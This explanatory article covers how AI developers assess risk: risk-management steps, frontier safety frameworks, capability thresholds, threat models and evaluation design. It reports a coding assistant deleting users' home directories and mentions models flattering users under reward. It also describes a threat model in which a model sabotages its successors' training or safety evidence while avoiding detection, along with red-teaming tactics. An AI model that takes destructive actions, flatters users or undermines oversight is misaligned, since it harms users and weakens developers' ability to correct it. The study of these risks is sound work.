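# How AI developers assess risk while building models

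## What risk assessment means when building an AI model

In AI development, risk assessment means identifying the harms a model could cause, estimating how likely and severe they are, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. The main companies doing this work build general-purpose AI models, which learn from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Each company largely assesses its own model, often before anyone outside has seen it, and then decides whether to train it further, use it internally or release it.

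AI risk management takes its structure from older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in dividing it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In planning, the developer sets the scope and decides how much risk would be acceptable. The next three steps make up the risk assessment, and mitigation acts on its result. After reducing a risk, the developer must assess what is left of it, so the steps form a loop.

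### A coding assistant that can delete files

A coding assistant is an AI model that can read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's computer. If the programmer types "clean the folder", expecting to lose a few temporary files, the assistant might run a command that erases everything in it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the tests and safeguards for a model of this type, gives "clean the folder" as an example of an instruction that can hide a dangerous operation.

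The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Here the hazard is a destructive command from a model that has permission to delete, and the harm is the lost work. Likelihood is how often this happens. Severity is how bad the loss is, which can range from an hour's edits that the programmer restores from a backup to years of files with no other copy. Risk combines likelihood and severity, and it also depends on how much people use the product. If an assistant handled ten million tasks a day and destroyed files in one task per million, users would lose files about ten times a day.

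A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, and OpenAI used several. It had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task, so it changed the model's reinforcement learning (RL), the part of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for results. A simulated user repeatedly made conflicting edits, and the model earned a reward for leaving them alone. OpenAI also added instructions for the assistant to ask about conflicting edits before proceeding, and built a new test for destructive actions. These measures are meant to make destructive actions less likely. The sandbox, an isolated environment that by default blocks network access and confines edits to the current project, mainly limits the severity of the harm, because a mistaken deletion can still ruin the project but cannot affect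 the rest of the disk.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In July 2026, for example, an assistant running a later model, GPT-5.6, wiped some users' home directories, the folders that hold their personal files. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのCodexに不具合、ホームディレクトリを削除する恐れ* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, this happened only when several conditions held at once. The user had granted full access and was running the assistant without a sandbox, and the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the home directory in order to set up a temporary folder. It then deleted the home directory by mistake.

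OpenAI said there were only "a handful" of cases and called them extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, while two developers had complained publicly that their files were gone for good. Estimating the likelihood also requires knowing how many people ran the assistant in that mode. The damage could be severe because nothing confined it without the sandbox, so users depended on the model's trained caution. OpenAI had designed the training described in February for an earlier model and a different kind of deletion, the overwriting of a user's edits.

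OpenAI could have removed the full-access mode, but a sandbox also blocks some of the things users want done. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes trying to eliminate all risk as counterproductive and uses the term "risk tolerance" for an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. The organisation sets the tolerance, but NIST also points out that residual risk falls directly on users and other affected people.

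### The stages of development and what a developer can still change

A developer can make this kind of assessment at any point from the first plan for a model to its withdrawal. Bengio and colleagues describe six stages, which overlap in practice: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring with updates. Planning comes before all of them, and internal use often comes before public release. One assessment is not enough for the whole sequence. NIST warns that risk measured early may differ from risk measured later, because some risks lie dormant and grow as a system changes.

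During planning there is no model to test, so the developer has to work from experience with earlier models, forecasts and threat models. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where the AI model makes a difference. The developer can still change any part of the plan or decide not to build the model. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) places an initial go/no-go decision after this mapping of uses and possible harms. The developer of a coding assistant, for example, should ask at this stage whether it needs to be able to delete anything outside one project. However, Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse a system.

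During pre-training, the model gains its broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before the run begins, the developer can remove dangerous material from the data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering limits broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours, and that filters are costly and make errors on datasets this large. Filtering would be a poor remedy for the deleted files, since ordinary software work is full of commands that erase things.

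Once training is under way, the developer can test checkpoints (saved versions of the model), change the remaining training data, tighten security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or stop. Removing what the model has already learned is much harder. "Unlearning" methods exist, but the suppressed knowledge can come back and the model's other abilities can get worse. Starting again is expensive because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

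Post-training turns the raw model into something useful, and RL is one of the main methods. Developers can change the tasks, the rewards and the simulated environments, and they typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. OpenAI's simulated user is part of this stage. Post-training also introduces a good deal of new risk, because a reward captures only part of what a developer wants. For example, a model rewarded for answers people like may learn to flatter them. Recent gains in ability have also come increasingly from post-training, so reassuring test results for the pre-trained model can soon be out of date.

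The developer then builds a product around the model, with an interface, tools, permissions and filters. It can change all of these without retraining the model, so it can add safeguards quickly during integration. Safeguards can also be lost just as quickly, as happened to users who ran Codex without a sandbox. Testers who examine the model alone will miss risks that arise only once it can access files or the internet.

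Companies can begin using a model internally well before they release it, and leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to customers. At this stage, the company controls every copy as long as its security holds. It can remove the model's tools, give fewer staff access, record what the model does or train it further, all without affecting customers. But the model may already be working on the company's real code and data, so it could cause harm before release.

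At release, the developer chooses who gets the model and in what form. It can start with a small group of vetted users, offer access only through its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can later change the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall published weights that other people have copied.

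Monitoring after release provides evidence that earlier tests could not, because users do things testers never thought of. In the Codex case, two developers complained publicly before OpenAI explained what had happened. The Decoder reported that the company then began revising its documentation, steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards. These measures help later users but do not restore files already lost. Larger repairs also become more disruptive as a model spreads, since many other products may depend on it.

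### Product risk management and frontier safety frameworks

Most of the reasoning so far would apply to any software that can do damage, and general standards for AI are similarly broad. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first issued in 2023 and now under revision, is voluntary and intended for organisations of every size and sector. Its four functions are "govern" (assign responsibility and set policy), "map" (establish the context and the possible harms), "measure" (test and track those harms) and "manage" (respond to them). The framework covers harms ranging from injury to one person to damage to society or the environment, and it includes privacy and fairness as well as safety. It does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

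ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the two main international standards bodies, sets requirements for the system an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Ziosi and colleagues place it among standards that mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or a few, and that largely predate today's general-purpose models. They also note that standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes a company's own losses and opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that insures itself against claims for deleted files has therefore treated a risk in the ISO 31000 sense without making its users any safer.

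Frontier safety frameworks are much narrower. In them, developers of the most capable ("frontier") models state which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given danger level. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The OpenAI report on GPT-5.3-Codex includes both approaches. It covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied extra cybersecurity safeguards under that framework because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger level. Accidental file deletion is in none of the framework's categories, and the report covers it separately under safeguards specific to the model.

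Product assessors usually start from a use and ask what could go wrong. A frontier framework also differs in that it starts from an ability and commits the company in advance to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of it, called a capability threshold. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the company will strengthen its security, its controls on use and its monitoring. Harm also depends on who tries to use the ability and what stands in their way. But testers can examine an ability directly, whereas nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and that they do not fully align with international risk management standards.

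The two approaches overlap on catastrophic risks. NIST says that where such risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. It does not say how a developer would recognise that point while a model is still in training, and capability thresholds are an attempt to define it in advance. Because frontier frameworks have a narrow focus, they give less attention to serious but more familiar harms, such as unlawful surveillance or sexual images made without consent, so they cannot replace ordinary product risk management.

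### Where the frameworks came from and what they share

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The policies were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

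METR identified nine common elements and counted how many of the twelve policies contain each.

| Element | What the company sets out | Policies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on what the model will do for users | 12 |
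| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back or withdraw a model for lack of adequate safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model for the same reason | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Effort to bring out the most the model can do in tests | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | How often it tests, and at which stages | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
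| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

The elements depend on one another. A threshold is effective only if the company tests for it at the right time and tries hard enough to bring out the model's full ability, but fewer policies include this full elicitation than any other element. Conditions for halting development matter most for harms that could occur before release, such as theft of the weights or damage during internal use, and four of the twelve policies have no such conditions. METR counts only whether an element is present, so a firm commitment and a loose statement of intent count the same. All twelve policies provide for revision, so a company can tighten its limits as it learns more, but it can also relax them.

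## Choosing which risks to assess and where to set the limits

A general-purpose model could contribute to more kinds of harm than any company can test for, so a developer has to choose which risks deserve a threshold before deciding where to set it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* gives the companies' own account of how they choose. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

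### Criteria for selecting a risk

According to the Forum, frontier safety frameworks suit risks with four features. The model must add to the danger, compared with what people can already do using tools such as search engines. The harm must be severe and large in scale, meaning serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. There must be a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely. Finally, the harm must happen too fast for anyone to respond, or be impossible to undo. Help with a biological weapon can meet all four conditions. A coding assistant that wipes a home directory may do irreversible damage, but the scale is far too small, so developers handle that risk through ordinary product risk management.

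Companies differ on how severe a harm must be to count, and OpenAI uses two definitions. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people and cost $5 billion would meet the second definition but not the first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

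A company has to identify possible risks before it can apply these criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared five developers' frameworks as they stood in September 2025. Anthropic drew on commissioned research, expert forecasters and conversations with other companies. Its policy did not specify how it would look for new kinds of risk before release, although its red-teaming might find some. Meta held workshops with specialists to look for new catastrophic outcomes, and designed new assessments if it found any. Google DeepMind credited "early research" for its choice of risk domains and described no formal process. The Institute found no public framework for three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud).

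### How a threat model works

After selecting a risk, a developer builds a threat model. The developer names the actor and the steps the actor would take to cause harm, then identifies the obstacles at each step and which of them the AI model could remove. Analysts can work backwards from a disaster or forwards from one of the model's abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum finds that good threat modelling usually combines the two.

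Suppose the actor is a small group whose members have ordinary science degrees and want to make a known biological weapon. They have to obtain what they need, produce the agent and release it. They can find a lot of published information without an AI model, so a model that summarises papers changes little for them. However, laboratory work often fails for reasons that a beginner cannot diagnose, and this group has no experienced colleague to ask. A model that can diagnose these failures with a specialist's skill removes one of the main obstacles.

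How much a model adds to the risk depends on which obstacle it removes. Suppose, for illustration, that the group has a one in two chance of obtaining what it needs, a one in fifty chance of producing the agent, and a one in two chance of releasing it. If the steps are independent, its overall chance of success is one in 200. A model that raises the chance of production to one in five makes the overall chance ten times higher, or one in 20. A model that instead made the first step certain would only double the overall chance. Testers and the people who design safeguards should therefore concentrate on the hardest step.

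A team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could handle routine laboratory work, but to design a new weapon it would need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could stand in for such a specialist. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacles include access to fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply. OpenAI cites these obstacles as a reason to concentrate its safeguards on biological and chemical threats, and adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

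In misalignment risks, the actor is the AI model itself. Anthropic considers a model that its developer relies on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems. Such a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. To succeed, it would need access, the skill to avoid detection, and a tendency to act this way, so a developer can look for evidence about each.

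Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. In the 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not published complete risk models or lists of scenarios in their frameworks. xAI had gone further on biological and chemical weapons. It worked with outside specialists to identify five critical steps at which its models should refuse substantial help, but it did not combine them into full scenarios. If a company has misjudged which step is hardest, its tests could measure the wrong ability and give a reassuring result.

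### The current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly raises the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it opens up a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are CB-1, for known types of chemical and biological weapon, and CB-2, for new ones. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. The table summarises the main definitions in OpenAI's 2025 framework, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

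| Threshold | Ability that triggers it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without a person |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
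| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develops ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind |
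| Anthropic, AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm at a severe scale |

The companies define their biological thresholds in similar terms, but they measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta and Microsoft compare a new model with what is already available, including other companies' models. If a rival has already released something just as helpful, the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold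 but stay below Meta's.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. At double the speed, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

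In 2025 an earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a lower threshold, at the ability to automate entry-level research work completely. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Later that month it published a complete rewrite of the policy. The July version has no equivalent lower threshold, although Anthropic allows that earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible. A company has good reason to drop a threshold it cannot measure, but Anthropic did so just as its models were getting close, which left a wide gap before the next limit. It did not want to rely on subjective assessments alone, and when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, before the rewrite, it had already promised a sabotage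 risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

The companies also differ in what they require at a threshold. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release and suitable security during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company had applied the Critical level for the first time in September 2026, to Astra, for the cybersecurity ability in the table.

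For each threshold, Anthropic publishes what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. At CB-2, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and share warning signs with policymakers. Its stricter recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that stopped might leave AI development to less careful ones. When Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate its plans from these recommendations, it also dropped its earlier pledge to pause. By Anthropic's own account, reaching CB-2 does not commit it to everything needed to keep the risk reliably low.

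Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals, so one model could test below a Critical Capability Level and its successor could cross that level before the next test. The Future of Life Institute describes the company's early-warning evaluations, which are intended to flag this possibility. Suppose, for example, that a dangerous level corresponds to solving ten difficult tasks and that models usually gain three tasks between rounds of testing. An alert at seven would give the company time to prepare, but it would have less time, or none, if a model improved faster than forecast.

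### Revisions since August 2026

OpenAI is rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The report followed a test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the same day, names that incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version of the framework by the end of November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These requirements change what a model must pass but do not redefine High or Critical.

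Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes made that year to the company's weapons and AI research thresholds. In May, Anthropic reworded CB-2, a weapons threshold, to more closely match the threat it was worried about. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in November that it might soon reach its threshold for accelerated AI progress. It had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data and was considering an update to the policy. It also admitted that it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately.

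Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic has activated part of its policy. This second-hand evidence is thin and does not establish that a model crossed a threshold, but it is a reason to treat the matter as unsettled.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

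A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how much harm is likely given the model's safeguards, its users and the outside world. A model has the same abilities whether it runs behind filters on the developer's servers or anyone can download its weights, but the risk may be very different.

The expected harm from one kind of misuse can be estimated simply as the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the damage from each success. Capability tests give evidence about how far the model could raise the chance of success. They cannot show how many people will try, whether those people can get the materials, or whether the authorities will catch them. If estimates of the number of attempts differ by a factor of a hundred, so will estimates of the risk, even when everyone agrees on what the model can do.

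Developers use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk because they can test abilities directly. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this "if-then" approach, which calls for safeguards once a model crosses a set ability limit, avoids spending on safeguards too early or adding them too late. After a model crosses the limit, the developer also judges whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or train it further.

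The standards for this second judgement are vague. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Meta comes closer to a true risk threshold because its rating depends on how it plans to release the model, so the same model can fall into a higher category if Meta publishes the weights than if it limits access. But Meta also relies on qualitative descriptions, and the developer decides how much mitigation is enough.

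Using capability as a stand-in for risk can also mislead. A model may cross a capability threshold while other obstacles keep the actual risk low. Risk can also grow without any model crossing a threshold, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a company accepts any model that raises risk by less than 15 per cent over what is already available. Five models in a row, each adding 10 per cent, would all be acceptable, but together they would raise risk by about 61 per cent.

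A fixed baseline would reveal that growth, but the Forum objects that it could hold back a careful developer while others released similar models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework therefore lets the company relax its requirements if a rival has released a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, admit the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but one company's decision can still lower another's standard.

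### Should the limits be numbers?

A numerical limit might be that a model must not add more than a one in a million chance per year of an incident killing a thousand people. An outsider could compare the company's estimate with the limit, and the company would find it harder to change its standard without anyone noticing. It would also be easier to see small increases from several models adding up. Numbers also make compliance easier to check. In a 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Nobody could detect such a small breach of a rule to test "regularly". Anthropic concedes that under its current policy, which relies on arguments for safety, developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

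The Frontier Model Forum replies that the data do not yet support such limits. Nuclear engineers can often draw on records of how frequently components fail. AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes, so the numbers they do give often come from experts' estimates. Attackers, unlike mechanical parts, also adapt to safeguards. A figure of one in a million could suggest far more knowledge than anyone has, and a company could adjust its assumptions until its estimate met the limit.

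Anthropic's first policy included a rule that looked precise but that the company had no way to apply. The rule set a safety margin for a sixfold increase in the scale of a model. The 2024 review found that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. Anthropic explained that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence, and it relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

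Some companies set numerical thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI defines catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage. OpenAI's legal threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage covers only severity, so it doesn't establish whether a one in a hundred chance of such an incident is acceptable.

The lack of data is a good reason not to base a release decision on a single figure, but a weaker reason to publish no figures at all. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that makes these estimates could publish them as ranges, along with the assumptions that affect them most, using methods from older industries' numerical risk models. Readers could then see whether two companies disagreed about the model, the attackers or the risk they were willing to accept.

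OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better prediction. It could give companies a common measure if they agreed on the same test text and method. But it measures general ability, so it would not show whether a model can help with a weapon. OpenAI did not propose a specific value.

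### Orphan risks and the case of persuasion

The criteria for selecting risks also exclude some, which Andrew Maynard calls "orphan risks" in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026). He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four filters. A risk is more likely to stay in a company's own framework if the company can measure it, if it is severe enough, if someone can audit how the company handles it, and if managing it does not put the company at too great a disadvantage against competitors. Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

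He relies on public documents, which show what companies were willing to write down but not everything they do. The paper is a preprint that he rewrote from a draft produced with an Anthropic model. But readers can check its main example, persuasion, against OpenAI's documents.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four risk categories, with levels from low to critical. The company removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and said it would handle the problem through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Maynard accepts that these measures are real, but points out that they have no published thresholds and no responses fixed in advance.

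OpenAI now argues that many of the risks from influence campaigns are easier to address by monitoring a model in use than by testing it before release. The argument is reasonable because these campaigns work through many people, who can ignore or answer them, and their effects are hard to trace to one model. A test of a single conversation may reveal little about how a model would affect an election.

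In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI for dropping its persuasion threshold. He noted that the old Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly contribute to severe harm, even if ordinary political advertising could not. OpenAI could therefore have kept a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary persuasive answers.

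To justify a threshold for persuasion, a developer would need to show more than that a model can change people's minds, since OpenAI's test was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The developer would need a threat model that traces how changed beliefs could lead to a severe outcome and accounts for the people and institutions that might interrupt that process.

OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes "harmful manipulation", a category that covers influence operations and election interference. Maynard attributes the return to regulation because he sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown. The documents support his explanation. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet its legal obligations, and the European code of practice it signed requires companies to consider harmful manipulation.

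Google DeepMind included the same risk in its framework in September 2025, so company frameworks can cover it, whether or not the code influenced that decision. Anthropic left persuasion out of its policy at the time because it did not think the risk was well enough understood, and the July 2026 version still has no threshold for it.

A developer may list a risk without setting a limit for it. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and doesn't define levels of ability for it, although it does so for cyberattacks and biological weapons. That document would not commit OpenAI to any particular response if its next model were twice as persuasive as the last one.

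## Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour

A capability threshold describes an ability in words, so a developer needs tests, called evaluations or "evals", to judge whether a model has it. Some evals measure what a model can do at its best, and others measure what it tends to do, for instance when a user asks for something harmful. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety eval" for tests of this tendency. Developers need both kinds of test because a model with a dangerous ability may still refuse almost every request to use it, while a model that agrees to everything may be too weak to help much.

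### One evaluation from start to finish

In the earlier example of a small group trying to make a known biological weapon, a main obstacle was diagnosing failed experiments, so evaluators would test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* uses the term "bottleneck assessment" for a test of whether a model can remove such an obstacle. If the model cannot, the risk stays low even if many people get the model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also begins test design with the threat model.

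A developer can first run a new model on standard biology tests and compare it with an older model already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer may stop there and skip the bottleneck assessment. If the model appears able to remove every known obstacle, the developer can simulate a large part of the threat, for example by asking novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps with and without the model. The Forum presents these as steps that each require more resources than the last, although developers often run them in parallel.

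For the troubleshooting test, the developer might ask working biologists to write 200 descriptions of failed experiments, each with a marking scheme. The tasks must be hard enough to separate good models from better ones. They should also be new, because a model trained on the questions may have memorised the answers. The developer words each problem in several ways to check that the score does not depend on one phrasing, and gives the same problems to human specialists for comparison.

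Developers also have to choose which checkpoint to test. A model fresh from pre-training may not follow instructions well enough for its score to be informative. The finished model may refuse to answer, and a tester who counts refusals as wrong answers will underestimate what it knows. Developers therefore run some tests with the usual safeguards switched off. They may also test several checkpoints, since later training can add or weaken abilities. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of an Anthropic model that was better at AI research than the version the company released. A low score for the early version would have been reassuring about the released one, but not the other way round.

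To get the chosen checkpoint's best performance, testers can put worked examples in the prompt, let the model reason at length, give it tools or allow it many attempts. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The higher figure matters more for an expert, who could pick the right answer out of ten, than for a novice, who might not recognise it.

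Developers often use another AI model to score the answers because human specialists are slow and expensive. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that these graders may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. A grader might, for example, pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts before relying on them.

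Finally, the developer compares the score with a limit. Suppose specialists solve 60 per cent of the problems and the model solves 52 per cent. If the limit is 60 per cent, the model passes. But the testers may have missed some of its ability, and users may later find better ways to prompt it. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a safety buffer for both reasons. If the limit were lowered to 45 per cent, the same score would lead to stronger safeguards or a more demanding test. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies were similarly cautious in 2025. The companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with added safeguards.

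The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that if a developer runs the same tests on many checkpoints and adjusts training until most checkpoints pass, the released model is bound to pass. The result may then show only that the developer fixed the cases it tested. One remedy is to keep some tests from the people who train the model and run those tests once, near the end.

### What different tests can show

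The troubleshooting test is automated, meaning that software can run it without a person in the conversation. Developers also use red-teaming, trials with human participants, and content-safety tests, which examine how a model responds to sensitive or harmful requests.

| Method | What testers do | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Run a fixed set of tasks and score the answers | How well the model does on those tasks, and how it compares with others | Whether a real person could make use of the answers |
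| Red-teaming | Search for inputs that make the model or its safeguards fail | That a particular weakness exists | How many weaknesses the testers missed |
| Human uplift trial | Give the model to some participants and not to others | How much the model changes what those people achieve | What other users or newer models could do |
| Content-safety test | Send harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests | How often the model responds badly to them | How it responds to requests unlike those in the test |

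Red-teamers look for weaknesses in a model with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. One success is enough to prove a weakness, but finding none may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the testers lacked time, skill or access. A report that red-teamers "found nothing" is therefore of little use without details of the time, skill and access they had.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis recommends reading AI evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In her example, a study finds that treated cells contain less of a protein and concludes that the treatment stops cells from producing it, but the cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a high score on written biology questions is good evidence that a model can answer the questions, but weak evidence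 that a beginner using the model could do the work in a laboratory. To test that, researchers have to observe beginners attempting the laboratory work with the model.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous content) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group.

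The participants then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

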